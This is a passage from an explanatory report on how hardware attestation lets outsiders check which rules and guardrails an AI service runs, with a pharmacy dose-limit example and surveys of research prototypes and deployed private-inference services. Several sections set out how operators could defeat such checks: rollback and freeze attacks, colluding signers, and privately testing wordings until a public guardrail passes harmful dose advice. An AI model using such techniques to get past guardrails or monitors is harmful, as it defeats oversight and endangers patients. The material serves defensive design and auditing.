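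The processor's firmware also needs a minimum version, because an old release may have known security holes. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a pre-launch audit of WhatsApp's AI service, which found that the app accepted the firmware's own statement of its patch level. Compromised firmware could falsify that statement. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, has fixed the flaws the audit found. Sol PBC's app instead reads the level from the chip's certificate and refuses anything below a minimum. However, jer and extro say the minimum is the level their machines had during testing, which may not be AMD's newest.

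### Thresholds, counters and expiry dates

Developers of software update systems faced the same problem long before developers of AI services did. Work on The Update Framework, an open specification for update systems, began in late 2009. It builds on earlier research in which Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers, the programs that install and update software on Linux.

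The Update Framework's *Security* page describes several attacks. In a rollback attack, someone offers the client files older than those it has already seen. In a freeze attack, someone keeps offering the files the client already has, so that it does not detect newer ones. In a mix-and-match attack, someone combines files that never belonged together, such as version 8 of the pharmacy's published rules with version 7 of its guardrail settings. A manifest with a single top hash rules out the mix-and-match attack, but the other two need further defences.

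*Threshold signatures* protect against unauthorised versions. The client accepts a list of approved files only if it is signed with a minimum number of different keys. The keys that approve files must stay offline, so a thief would have to steal several of them from several places.

*Version counters* protect against rollback. Every signed list has a number. The client keeps the latest list it has accepted in permanent storage and rejects any list with a lower number. This doesn't protect a newly installed app, because it has no saved list to compare against. It also can't detect a freeze, because if the operator withholds newer lists, the client never sees a lower number.

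*Short-lived timestamps* cover those two cases. An automated process regularly signs a small statement that identifies the current lists and expires soon after. If the client's copy has expired and it can't get a newer one, it stops and reports a possible freeze attack. If each statement is valid for 24 hours, someone who blocks all newer statements can hide a new version for at most a day. The client needs a clock that the attacker can't reset.

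A machine uses the timestamp key unattended, so the key has to be online, where a thief is more likely to get it than the other keys. The Update Framework treats this risk as minimal because the key can't approve files. A thief could use it to keep new installations on an old version, but only until the signed lists for that version expired.

An AI service needs to take more care over who holds these keys, because the framework mainly defends against someone who sits between an honest publisher and the client, and here the publisher is the suspect. If the pharmacy chain held the timestamp key, it could go on signing statements that version 7 was current, and every newly installed app would accept them. Someone else therefore has to sign the timestamps, and if their server goes down for longer than a day, the assistant stops working for every patient whose app performs the check.

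The parties will also need to replace keys, for instance when a party leaves the agreement. The framework requires a new list of keys to be signed by enough keys from the old list and enough from the new one. If the old list required two signatures and the new one requires three, at least two keys from the old list and three from the new one must sign the change. Without this rule, the operator could replace the signers with friendlier ones and have them approve anything.

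Rollback can affect data as well as programs. Last year's copy of the pharmacy's drug interaction database still has its publisher's genuine signature, and whoever controls the machine can restore an old copy of its disk. *Rollbaccine* (2025) is about this attack on the kind of virtual machines AI services use. The same counter works here if the publisher numbers each copy of the database and the guardrail rejects any copy with a lower number than the last one it used, but the guardrail then has to keep that number somewhere the operator can't reset.

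### Releasing keys only to approved programs

All the checks so far run on the patient's phone, and an app that skips them gives no protection. Another approach is to deny an unapproved program something it needs to work.

Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* uses the example of a company that has spent millions of dollars training a model and wants to license it to a customer who can't copy it. The company gives the customer the encrypted weights. It gives the decryption key to a *key broker*, a program that itself runs in a TEE, along with a policy specifying which software may receive the key. When the customer's server starts, it sends the broker an attestation report. If the report matches the policy, the broker sends the key, and the server decrypts the weights inside its protected memory. If the customer starts the server with different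 software or different startup options, the broker doesn't send the key, and the weights stay encrypted.

The measurement again has to cover the right things. On Confidential AI's system, each virtual machine runs many separate programs that start after launch, so the launch measurement was the same for all of them. Any of those programs could have obtained a key meant for another, so the company had to add evidence of each program's identity. If the evidence did not cover the pharmacy's settings file, the broker would release the key to a guardrail with the limit set to 60.

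The method also needs a secret that the operator doesn't already have. An operator that trained its own model, or kept an unencrypted copy of the weights, could run the model with any guardrail or none. The broker gives a server its key when the server starts, so a server that received its key last month still has it in memory after the policy changes and can keep running under the old rules.

### Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework

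The party that writes a key broker's policy controls the upgrades. Two systems instead give that control to a formal procedure that the hardware enforces.

*Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Alder and colleagues, 2023) describes an open-source system from Microsoft for services shared by organisations that don't trust one another, such as a group of banks. *Operators* run the machines, and a separate group of *members* governs the service. Each machine, called a node, runs the service's code in a TEE. The nodes share a private key that identifies the service to its users and exists only in protected memory.

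The members write the voting rules in a script called the constitution. To change the service's code, a member proposes adding the new program's measurement to the accepted list, and the others vote. If the proposal passes, the operator can start nodes with the new program, and the existing nodes admit them after checking their attestation reports. A node running any other program never receives the service's private key, whatever the operator does. To prevent a return to the old code, the members must also vote to remove its measurement.

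A vote can be a short program. Microsoft's *Proposing and Voting for a Proposal* gives examples that accept every proposal, refuse every proposal, or accept a change to certificate lifetimes only if the new lifetime is a year or less. In the pharmacy case, the regulator could rebuild version 8 itself and submit a vote that accepts the proposal only if the proposed measurement matches its own.

The framework records each change in a ledger that uses the same kind of hash tree as a transparency log. Ordinary data in the ledger can be encrypted, but the governance records are public, so an auditor can read the history of code changes without a decryption key. The operator could still destroy the nodes and restore the service from an old copy of the ledger. Howard and colleagues made this detectable by giving the restored service a new identity key, so users who remember the old key will notice.

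The guarantee depends on correct hardware, correct code, and members who are independent of one another. Under those conditions, nobody has to trust any single member. Microsoft uses the framework in commercial products such as Azure Confidential Ledger. The paper's design uses Intel's older SGX processors and suits databases and ledgers better than large language models. A pharmacy chain would more plausibly use it to hold the list of approved versions and the decryption keys, and run the model elsewhere.

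### dstack and approval by public contract

dstack, an open-source framework for running programs in confidential virtual machines, keeps the list of approved versions on a blockchain, a public record that thousands of independent computers maintain together. Zhou, Wang and Yin (2025), in *Dstack*, start from the objection that a TEE protects a program while it runs but doesn't stop its developer from replacing a good program with a malicious one. Their answer is a *smart contract*, a program stored on a blockchain that runs according to its published code. Each application has its own contract, which lists the hashes of the versions allowed to run. An upgrade goes like this:

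1. The developers publish the new version and submit its hash to the contract.
2. The designated signers, who might include auditors and users' representatives, approve it, and the blockchain records each signature.
3. Once there are enough signatures, the contract adds the hash to its list.
4. dstack's key service, which also runs in TEEs, reads the list and begins giving the application's keys to machines that can prove they are running the new version.

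A machine running an unlisted version can start, but it can't decrypt the application's data or prove that it is the application. Because the key service is an obvious target, it can split its main secret among several nodes so that breaking into one reveals nothing useful. *TeeDAO* (2026) extends this idea to a committee of servers with different makes of TEE. The committee can expel a member when a manufacturer announces a flaw in that member's hardware.

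Each listed hash covers a file that describes the whole application, including its startup scripts and the exact versions of its components. Phala, the company behind dstack, says in *Understanding Onchain KMS* that changing any field produces a new hash. One field lists the names, but not the values, of the environment variables (settings passed in from outside at startup) that the program may read. A dose limit passed in that way could therefore change from 40 to 60 without a new hash or a vote.

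All this assumes that several people control the contract. By default the owner is whoever deployed the application, and that account can add a version by itself. Phala's *On-chain Governance Model* calls this suitable for development and testing. For real services it recommends five to seven signers from at least two organisations, approval by two-thirds of them, and a waiting period of 24 to 72 hours before any change takes effect. Shared approval and the waiting period are both optional.

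Attestation still leaves a service open to silent change if the developer alone controls upgrades. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes an auditor's work as looking for any place where whoever configures the system could change what runs without the attestation showing it. Even when there is no such place, a developer with sole control of upgrades can add a new hash to the list of accepted ones. The hash then appears in the attestation and on the blockchain, and every automatic check accepts it. Users would have to watch the contract themselves, and with no waiting period they could learn of the change only after it had taken effect.

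Lit Protocol's *Upgrade Governance* describes a live service with some of these protections. Any two of four signers can approve a new version, with no waiting period. Before signing, they are supposed to check that the version comes from reviewed source code, recompute its hash themselves and read what changed. One stolen key or one rogue employee is not enough to change the list of approved versions. But Lit Protocol says it controls the shared account that owns the contract, so users have less protection against the company itself. A different group, at Phala, controls the list of approved operating systems. Old versions also stay approved until the signers remove them, so Lit Protocol can go back to any of them without a vote. This helps when an update breaks something, but it also allows the rollback that the pharmacy's regulator would want to prevent.

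Besides slowing urgent fixes, a waiting period can delay the removal of an unsafe version. Phala applies the delay to both additions and removals, with no exception for emergencies, so a version with a newly discovered security hole keeps receiving keys for one to three days. A contract could instead delay additions and make removals immediate. Old versions would then have to be off the list already, or an attacker could force a rollback by removing the newest one.

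The key service also needs more scrutiny. zkSecurity's 2025 *Audit of dstack* recommended a further audit of the service because the first had overlooked parts of how it works. As of November 2026, Miller knew of no other professional audit of this software. Approved programs can also have bugs. That month, for example, an attacker exploited a flaw in software inside NEAR AI's TEE to run malicious code.

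### One amendment from start to finish

Suppose the pharmacy chain, the regulator, a pharmacists' association and a patients' group have agreed the rules for the medication assistant. Each has a signing key, and any three of the four can approve a change. Version 7 is in force, with a limit of 40 milligrams and the top hash 3ab6e05f. The regulator proposes version 8, which lowers the limit to 20 milligrams. The chain objects because it would have to hire more pharmacists, but the other three are in favour.

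1. **Build.** The parties build version 8 from its source and get the same top hash, 81c6fa27. They also calculate the measurement that a server running it should report. A line-by-line comparison of the manifests confirms that only the specification and the guardrail settings have changed.
2. **Sign.** The regulator, the association and the patients' group sign a record that contains the version number, the top hash, the expected measurement, a starting time and an expiry date a year away.
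3. **Log.** They submit the record to a public log run by an independent company, whose witnesses confirm that nobody has altered earlier entries. Version 8 takes effect 48 hours later.
4. **Release the key.** The chain licenses its model, and the supplier has encrypted the weights. At the starting time, the key broker adds version 8 to its list and removes version 7. The chain starts new servers, which prove that they are running version 8 and receive the key.
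5. **State what is current.** The company that runs the log signs a new statement every hour that names the current version. Each statement expires after 24 hours.
6. **Check.** A patient's app fetches the latest statement and confirms that it hasn't expired and that 8 is no lower than the highest version number the app has saved. It checks the three signatures and the log entry. Then it sends the chain's server a nonce, compares the measurement in the report with the one in the record, and encrypts the patient's question with the key in the report.

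The chain has three ways to get a looser limit than 20 milligrams. The table shows how each one fares against the app's checks.

| The chain's move | Genuine, fresh report | Three signatures | Entry in the log | Current version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs its own program with a limit of 60 | Passes | Fails | Passes, if the chain logs it | Fails |
| Goes back to version 7, with a limit of 40 | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
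| Gets two other parties to sign a version 9 with a limit of 60 | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The program with a limit of 60, whose top hash is d47c19a8, has no signature except possibly the chain's own, so the app does not send it the question. The key broker also withholds the model's key, which leaves the program with no model to run unless the chain has found another. The broker's check matters for patients who use the chain's website, which performs none of the app's checks.

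Going back to version 7 is harder to catch because its signatures and log entry are genuine and permanent. The broker won't give the key to a version 7 server that starts now, but the chain may have left old servers running with the weights already in memory. An app that has seen version 8 rejects these servers because 7 is a lower number. A newly installed app has no saved number and relies on the signed statement. The chain could intercept the new statements and replay the last one that named version 7, but this would work on that app for at most 24 hours after the change. The website's users have no such protection, and the old servers could keep answering them until somebody restarted the machines.

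No check stops the third move. Suppose the association comes to share the chain's worries about workload, the patients' group depends on the chain for funding, and both sign version 9. The regulator can see the record in the log during the 48 hours before the new version takes effect, and it can object in public or use its legal powers. But patients' apps will still accept the version because it followed the agreed procedure.

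The parties can make collusion harder by requiring more signatures, at a price. If any $k$ of $n$ parties can approve a change, then $k$ colluding parties can force one through, and

$$n - k + 1$$

parties can block one. With three of four, that means three to force a change and two to block it. If all four had to sign, the chain could no longer win by persuading two others, but it could have vetoed version 8 on its own and kept the limit at 40. Making the regulator's signature compulsory, together with any two of the others, would stop version 9 and still let version 8 through, though the regulator could then block any change it disliked. Whatever the rule, it counts keys, and if the chain quietly controls the patients' group, it has two of them.

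## Can attestation prove that a safety rule was applied to a given answer?

Even after a patient's app confirms that the pharmacy chain's server is running the current approved version, the patient still needs to know whether the guardrail checked a particular answer before it reached the phone, and whether its verdict was right. For example, a patient might ask about taking 50 milligrams a day under the original limit of 40. Researchers have built several prototypes in which hardware attests that the check ran, so an operator who skips it can't produce valid evidence for the answer. Whether the verdict was right depends mostly on the kind of rule.

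### A public guardrail around a private agent

In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) set out to catch developers who advertise a guardrail but don't run it. Developers usually want to keep their AI agents private because the prompts are trade secrets, so an outsider can't inspect the whole system. The researchers therefore put the agent and an open-source guardrail in the same TEE and measure only the public part.

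1. The developer launches a public program, the *wrapper*, which contains the guardrail and its settings. The hardware measures it.
2. The wrapper loads the private agent, which the measurement doesn't cover. Everything the agent receives, writes or asks other software to do passes through the wrapper.
3. A user sends a request $x$. The wrapper runs the agent, applies the guardrail and ends up with a response $r$.
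4. The wrapper asks the hardware for an attestation report that contains $H(x, r)$.

The user computes the expected measurement from the wrapper's source code, compares it with the one in the report, and checks that the report's hash matches the question and answer on the screen. Only the measured program could have put that hash in the report, and anyone can read its code to confirm that it adds the hash only after running the guardrail. The user can make these checks without learning anything about the agent.

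The team built this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's Nitro system. They tried two guardrails: Llama Guard 3, a language model from Meta that labels messages safe or unsafe, and Loki, a tool that checks factual claims by searching the web. They then tampered with a line of the guardrail's code 10 times, a random byte of the report 100 times and the response 100 times, and the user's check detected all 210 attempts. Hashes and signatures are designed to catch such changes, so the result mainly confirms that the team connected the parts correctly.

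The prototype has weaknesses elsewhere that an operator could exploit. Llama Guard didn't run in the TEE. The wrapper sent each message to OpenRouter, a commercial service that gives access to many models, and acted on the reply. The attestation report therefore shows that the wrapper asked for Llama Guard's verdict, but not which model gave it. Jin and colleagues leave users to decide whether to trust the outside service.

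Their demonstration on the messaging app Telegram also signs the response without the question. If the pharmacy assistant worked that way, the chain could take a signed "Yes, that dose is fine" given to someone who asked about 30 milligrams and show it to the patient who asked about 50.

The private agent is also a danger because it shares the TEE with the guardrail. If a bug in the wrapper lets the agent run commands, the agent could switch off the guardrail or request a report for text the guardrail never checked. Jin and colleagues suggest restricting the private part to prompts, which can't execute anything.

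The guardrails and the agent took 25% to 38% longer in the TEE than outside it, and in one test the average response took 2.8 seconds instead of 2.1. Producing the attestation report added a tenth of a second, and the user's software needed about 5 milliseconds to verify it. The rented machine cost 18.5 times as much because Nitro keeps the guardrail's whole operating system and software in memory, but the increase was only from about one cent an hour to 19, or roughly $140 a month. That figure excludes the language models, which ran elsewhere.

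### Evidence about the model as well

If a model applies the rule, the evidence should identify that model. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) uses a program in an Intel trusted execution environment (TEE) to hash the model, input and output of each calculation and put all three hashes in a report. This extends property attestation from a machine's software to a model's answers.

The tests used small models that predicted people's incomes, guessed ages from photographs and sorted film reviews. Producing an attestation report for every answer added between 39% and almost 4,000% to the running time. The increase was largest for the smallest model, which took far less time to answer than the processor took to write the report. Having the processor attest once to a signing key, then signing each answer with that key, added 17% to 117%.

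With large language models, hashing the weights is the slow step in producing the evidence. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on an Intel confidential virtual machine with an NVIDIA H100 GPU. For a single exchange with Llama-3.1-8B, producing the evidence raised the total time from 14.5 to 43.3 seconds, and hashing took 27 of the extra seconds. But one hash of the weights can serve a whole conversation, so over 50 questions the total rose only from 227 to 256 seconds, or 13%.

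They also produced evidence of how someone had fine-tuned a model, meaning trained it further on a smaller dataset. Training software reads records in random order from an ordinary disk, where the operator could swap them. Hashing the records one after another, as a measured boot does with programs, would give a different result for every order. The team instead hashed each record $d_i$ together with its position $i$ and multiplied the results:

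$$M = \prod_i h(d_i \,\|\, i) \bmod q$$

where $q$ is a large prime number. A product is the same in any order, but replacing a record or moving it to another position changes $M$. This added at most 2.3% to the time for fine-tuning. An outsider could then link an answer to a model, and the model to the data behind it.

Every link in that chain is evidence that a computation took place but, as Duddu and colleagues point out, not that it was correct. Even if a report shows that a developer trained a model with differential privacy, which limits what the model can reveal about any one person in its data, the privacy code may still have a bug.

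### Linking an answer to a safety audit

A patient might care less about which model answered than about whether it had passed a safety test. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a design with three protocols for showing this when the company won't reveal the model's weights and the auditor won't reveal the test questions, which the company could otherwise train the model to answer.

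- **Prepare.** The company sends its encrypted weights to a TEE, which makes a compressed copy and signs the hashes of both versions. This step is optional, and is useful when the full model doesn't fit in the TEE used for the audit.
- **Audit.** The company and the auditor each check a report from a newly started TEE and encrypt their files so that only it can read them. The program there runs the test and signs the score together with the hashes of the model, the test code and the test questions. The signed result goes into a transparency log.
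- **Inference.** The TEE that serves users fetches the audit result from the log and loads the model, stopping if the model's hash doesn't match. Each user gets an answer with a report that ties together the model, its score, the question and the answer.

A user who receives a harmful answer can take that report to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

The prototype ran a compressed Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights on a processor-only TEE and produced 1.8 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU. Schnabl and colleagues put its cost at 21.7 times that of the GPU, but their own prices of $5.80 per 100,000 tokens in the TEE and $0.12 on the GPU suggest about 48 times. The ratio of 21.7 fits the same kind of processor without a TEE. They expect a version that uses GPUs with TEE support to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary GPU inference.

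However, an audit score is an average, so it can't show whether the rule was applied to the one answer a patient received. In one test, the audited model produced toxic text in 2.4% of cases, and a report attached to any of those answers would still have been valid and cited the same score. The optional compression step weakens the link between audit and answer further, because the company may audit the compressed model and serve the full one. On a general-knowledge test, the compressed model answered 51.4% of questions correctly and the full model 58.9%. A regulator should insist on an audit of the version that patients use.

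### Preventing the substitution of a looser policy

The pharmacy's dose limit is the same for every patient, so the parties can sign it once. An agent that carries out tasks needs a different policy for each request. If someone asks it to summarise a report and email the summary to an auditor, it should be able to open that report, email that address and do nothing else. Something has to work out this policy from the request, and an operator could then enforce a looser one.

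Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026), in *KNOX*, designed a system that makes the substitution detectable. They intended it for regulatory sandboxes, the supervised environments in which companies can test AI systems under the EU's AI Act before releasing them. A planning model runs in a TEE and sees the user's request before the agent has read anything from outside. It writes an ordered list of the steps the agent should take. Software then adds the operating-system functions those steps need, the privacy laws that apply and the conditions for stopping. A key held in the TEE signs

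$$H(p, C, R, T, \Gamma)$$

where $p$ is the request, $C$ the catalogue of what each tool needs, $R$ the laws, $T$ the list of steps and $\Gamma$ the set of checks. An operator who replaced $\Gamma$ with something looser would get a different hash and have no signature for it. An operator who fed the planner different laws would also get a different hash, and a regulator who knows the right ones would notice.

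A monitor in the TEE then compares each action with the signed policy and blocks any that violate it. It adds every action and verdict to a chain of hashes, and the hardware signs the end of the chain, so the operator can't delete a blocked action from the record.

The team tested this on 400 scenarios, using three models in turn as the agent. Many of the scenarios involved *prompt injection*, where someone hides instructions for the agent in material it will read.

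| What the monitor checked | How it decided | Violations blocked | Permitted actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each step matched the plan | Compared hashes | 100% | 100% |
| Whether the operating-system functions were on the list | Compared with the list | 100% | 100% |
| Whether the agent had to stop | Fixed conditions | 100% | 100% |
| Whether sharing personal data was lawful | Asked a language model | 81.8% to 100%, depending on the agent | 90% to 96% |

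All this added less than 1% to the running time of agents already in a TEE. The 100% for operating-system functions applies only to those the monitor could see. A compromised tool can also call such functions from inside its own code. In a separate set of 100 cases, the monitor alone stopped 74%, and filters in the operating system stopped the rest.

Outsiders have less evidence about those filters than about the monitor. The hardware's report doesn't directly show that the system installed the right filters for a given request, and the team leaves that for future work. The team also assumes an attacker who can only plant hostile material for the agent to read, which is a weaker threat than a dishonest operator. The signature shows which policy the planner wrote from which inputs, but the planner is a language model, so the policy may be a poor reading of the request.

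### Exact rules and rules that need judgement

The last row of the table is different because a law on sharing personal data needs interpretation. For the other rows, code compares one thing with another, and if the right code ran on the right input, the system followed the rule.

Checking the dose limit takes more than an exact comparison, because the assistant answers in sentences. If it tells a patient to take two 20-milligram tablets every six hours, the daily dose is 160 milligrams, but that number isn't in the answer. The guardrail has to work it out before comparing it with the limit of 40. If it uses a second language model to do so, the result of the comparison depends on a step that can go wrong.

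The designers could avoid this by having the assistant put the dose in a fixed field, such as "daily total: 160 mg". The guardrail would check the field, and ordinary code would write the patient's message from it, so the message couldn't contradict the number, but the answers would be less fluent. KNOX could compare steps exactly because tools already take their instructions in fixed fields.

Other rules cannot be checked by code that compares a value with a limit. If the specification also forbids the assistant to discourage a patient from seeing a doctor, a model has to judge whether an answer complies. Attestation then shows only that this model, given this text, output *permitted*. Duddu and colleagues state in the definitions of their attestations that whether the judge was correct is a matter for testing.

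Jin and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 on ToxicChat, a collection of conversations between users and a chatbot. They measured *precision*, the share of flagged messages that really were unsafe, and *recall*, the share of unsafe messages that the guardrail flagged. The usual summary, F1, combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.59 \times 0.54}{0.59 + 0.54} \approx 0.56$$

For every 100 unsafe messages, the guardrail caught 54, missed 46, and wrongly flagged about 38 harmless messages. Each of the 46 missed messages could come with a valid proof that the guardrail had run.

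Better guardrails exist. On the same collection, under the more favourable of two scoring methods, *Exstill* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.83 for Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B but only 0.51 for Llama Guard 4, the successor to the model Jin and colleagues used. Scores also vary with the test. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), Llama Guard 3 missed 66% of the unsafe responses in one set. Proof that a strong guardrail ran therefore gives much stronger assurance than proof that a weak one did. Either way, the user learns which guardrail ran and can look up its performance, which isn't possible when a developer merely claims to have safety filters.

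### The operator can study a public guardrail

Users need the guardrail's source code to know what a proof means, but the operator can read it too. Suppose a language model checks the pharmacy assistant's answers, and the chain wants to approve 50 milligrams without paying a pharmacist. The chain can copy the guardrail to its own computers and try thousands of wordings until one passes, perhaps one that describes the dose as "a little over what the leaflet suggests". It then tells its private agent to use that wording. The attested machine has no record of the search and the wrapper's measurement stays the same, so patients who ask about 50 milligrams receive the bad advice with a genuine proof.

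Any guardrail can be fooled, and hostile users constantly try. They normally have to attack through the service, where the operator may notice and respond. Here, though, the operator is the attacker, and it can make unlimited attempts in private and control what the agent is told. Jin and colleagues acknowledge this problem and give the example of a financial news agent that gets false advice past its guardrail and still shows proof that the guardrail ran. They warn developers not to advertise such proof as proof of safety.

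One proposed solution is for verifiers to accept only guardrails that the research community has tested and considers best practice. Most users can't judge a guardrail from its code, so they would rely on published benchmarks and on the work of people who try to break it. This protects well against a developer who picks a weak guardrail or writes one that approves everything. It protects less well against a developer who attacks a good one, because a benchmark measures how often the guardrail errs on a fixed set of messages, and the developer needs only one wording outside that set that gets past it. A newly published attack can also suddenly make a trusted guardrail unreliable. The patient's app would then have to stop accepting it promptly, which requires the same version numbers and expiry dates as any other update.

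The regulator could instead hide the guardrail from the operator. Schnabl and colleagues already let an auditor load test questions that the company can't read, and a regulator could load a guardrail the same way and publish only its hash. Patients would then have to trust the regulator's opinion of the guardrail. The operator could still learn what the guardrail blocks by trial and error, since its agent would see which answers the guardrail rejected. But the trials would have to go through the regulator's program, which could report an unusual number of rejections.

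Giving up some of the agent's secrecy would also help. Jin and colleagues leave the agent out of the measurement to protect the developer's prompts. If the pharmacy's manifest includes a salted hash of the prompt, the regulator can demand to read the prompt that matches it, and the pharmacy would find it hard to explain an instruction to describe doses in a peculiar way.

Publishing the guardrail for an exact rule carries almost no risk. Everyone is supposed to know that the limit is 40, and knowing how the code compares two numbers doesn't help anyone get 50 past it.

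### What a proof checker would add

Tests cover only the messages that somebody tried, while a proof can cover every possible message. This is the attraction of guaranteed safe AI. For the pharmacy, the theorem would be that for every message $m$ the guardrail can let through,

$$\text{dose}_W(m) > 40 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{approved}(m)$$

Here $\text{dose}_W(m)$ is the daily dose in milligrams that the message $m$ recommends, according to the world model $W$, and $\text{approved}(m)$ means that a pharmacist has signed off on the message. If the proof assumes nothing about what the language model writes, it holds even when the operator has instructed the model to evade the guardrail. Studying the code then does not help the operator get around the guardrail, because the theorem covers every possible wording.

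None of the prototypes described here contains such a proof checker. Duddu and colleagues found earlier work on formally verified agents unsuitable for their purpose because a regulator would have to trust the developer's word about the proofs. Running the proof checker in a TEE would remove that objection, provided the evidence covered the right parts.

| Part | Must the hardware attest it? | Reason |
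|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Yes | A substitute could accept any proof |
| Specification | Yes | A proof that no dose above 60 gets through would also be valid |
| World model | Yes | With the wrong tablet strength, 80 milligrams can count as 40 |
| Guardrail and its settings | Yes | The proof applies to that exact program |
| The proof | No | The proof checker rejects a wrong one |
| Whatever found the proof | No | Its mistakes would show up as a wrong proof |
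| Language model | Not for this theorem | The proof allows for any text it writes |

The operator could show the proof checker one guardrail program and run another. To prevent this, the attested software has to hash the program it checked, start that same program, and give the key for signing answers only to it. An answer signed with that key would then have come from a guardrail with a valid proof.

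The arrangement would also reduce what outsiders have to review. Instead of the language model's billions of weights, they could review the proof checker, the specification and the world model, which could be quite small for a dose limit. Someone would still have to decide whether the world model is right. It might convert tablets to milligrams correctly but leave out the same painkiller in a cold remedy the patient is also taking. The theorem would then be true, but the patient would still exceed the limit.

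The theorem also needs a formal specification. "No more than 40 milligrams a day" is easy to formalize, but "Do not discourage the patient from seeing a doctor" has no agreed formal definition. The pharmacy would still need a model to judge each answer against that rule, and the patient would get a proof of which model judged it.

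## Which AI services let outsiders check what is running, and how have they failed?

By late 2026 several companies were running language models inside TEEs and letting customers check the attestation reports. These services, called *private inference* or *confidential inference*, offer evidence that the company running the model can't read or keep what people send it. The companies promise much less about how the model behaves, such as when it refuses a question or calls in a human. But the privacy evidence is about the software, which may also contain the rules, so these services are the closest thing in use to what the pharmacy's regulator would want.

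### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company publishes the measurements of every version of the server software in a public transparency log. Before sending anything, the device checks the servers' attestations against the log, and it encrypts its request only to the keys of servers that match. The machines that relay the request inside the data centre don't have those keys.

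The evidence covers more than the launch measurement of an ordinary confidential virtual machine does. A server runs only code that Apple has signed for that server, and nobody can add code while it is running. Apple left out remote login and debugging tools. The model's files have the same protection as the code. The device's request also names the model and its settings, so Apple couldn't switch to a cheaper model or change the sampling settings without updating either the device's software or the logged server software.

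Apple also tried to make it hard to treat one person differently from everyone else, which is the kind of hidden change that worried Forethought. The request doesn't identify the user, a relay run by another company hides the device's internet address, and a single-use token shows that the device is entitled to the service without showing whose it is. Each device encrypts its request for only a few of the servers, so an engineer with one altered server couldn't steer a chosen user to it. Approved software could still treat a question differently based on its content, but the code for doing so would be in the version that everyone gets.

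Apple publishes the image of every version of the software, so researchers can examine it. They can also run a slightly modified copy on a Mac, in what Apple calls the Virtual Research Environment. Apple has released source code for only some security-critical parts, including, according to SecurityWeek, the component that checks attestations and the one that manages the transparency check on the device. Researchers can hash an image and find the hash in the log, but they can't rebuild the whole image from source and have to work out what much of it does from machine code.

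Apple may also publish the image late, because it allows itself up to 90 days after the log entry. Under the same rule, the pharmacy chain could log its 60-milligram version on the day it went live. The regulator would see a new hash at once but might wait almost three months to see the new limit. Apple also decides alone which versions its devices accept. The log makes those versions public, but no other party has to sign them.

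### What outsiders have found, and the move to Google's data centres

Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a flaw that a security researcher found using the Virtual Research Environment. The flaw was in the program that sets up a server as it starts, and it let an attacker write files with full administrator rights. The researcher used it to send the server's activity data to his own machine, and Apple paid him $150,000. Apple's published source code contained a function for validating the configuration involved, but it was empty.

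In MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), an entry in the public register of security flaws, Apple says that an attacker in a privileged position on the network might have been able to leak sensitive information, and that a new release fixed the problem. The flawed program was part of the software Apple had approved, so a server running it would have passed every device's check.

Apple also pays for more traditional assurance. Ernst & Young examined the company's controls over the system that sets up these servers, covering the year to April 2026, and Apple (2026) published the report. Outsiders can't repeat that examination, so they have to trust the accountants.

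In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, where its most demanding models run on NVIDIA GPUs and Intel processors. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that Apple still approves all the software and that its devices will trust no other software. Apple keeps a ledger of every Google machine in the fleet. For components that could leak user data if an attacker took them over, the attestation relies on at least two independent manufacturers, so one dishonest or careless manufacturer can't defeat it alone. Apple promised to publish all the programs for inspection and to phase in the full protections during a preview over the summer. Google Cloud (2026) says the platform meets Apple's goals for security and transparency.

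Publishing a program is easier than letting others rebuild it. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, reports that outsiders can't reproduce the firmware of Google Cloud's confidential machines because Google compiles its own variant with in-house tools. The post covers Google's general cloud service and doesn't discuss Apple's. Apple says its transparency rules extend to firmware, so researchers should at least get the compiled firmware to inspect.

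### Meta, Google and Cohere

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that Meta can't read them, and Meta's Private Processing lets users have an AI model summarise them inside a TEE. Trail of Bits audited the system before launch and found 28 problems, eight of them high-severity. Several arose because the measurement didn't cover something that affected the machine. The machines loaded startup settings after the processor had taken the measurement, so a malicious insider at Meta could have used those settings to run unapproved code on an approved machine. The measurement also left out the tables that describe the hardware to the operating system.

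A third problem was that old reports contained no nonce, so an attacker who broke into one machine once could have impersonated it indefinitely. Before launch, Meta fixed 16 of the 28 problems completely and four partly, and explained why it left the other eight, which were minor, unfixed. Meta now records where its builds come from and publishes the identities of approved machines in external logs, but outsiders still can't fully reproduce the software images.

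Google announced a similar service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. Phones use attestation to connect to protected machines in Google's cloud, which run its Gemini models on Google's own chips. The security company NCC Group reviewed the system and concluded that Google had limited the risk of users' data being exposed, unless Google as a whole organisation decided to expose it. That is a good result for privacy against hackers and rogue employees, but a silent amendment may be a decision by the whole organisation, which these limits don't cover.

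Each business that buys Cohere's encrypted Model Vault gets its own deployment. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, quotes a Cohere director who said that every answer comes with an attestation report, but Kerner found it unclear whether verification happens on every request or only when the machine starts. In September 2026, Cohere still planned to release the full serving software as open source, while its documentation describes the server software as already open source and reproducible. These statements may refer to different parts of the software.

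| Service | Source published | Build reproducible | Public log | Who checks the reports | Cover for prompts, filters and weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Security-critical parts | Not as a whole | Yes, for all server code | The user's device | Filters on the server and weights are covered; the device sends the prompt |
| Google | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | The user's device | Unclear |
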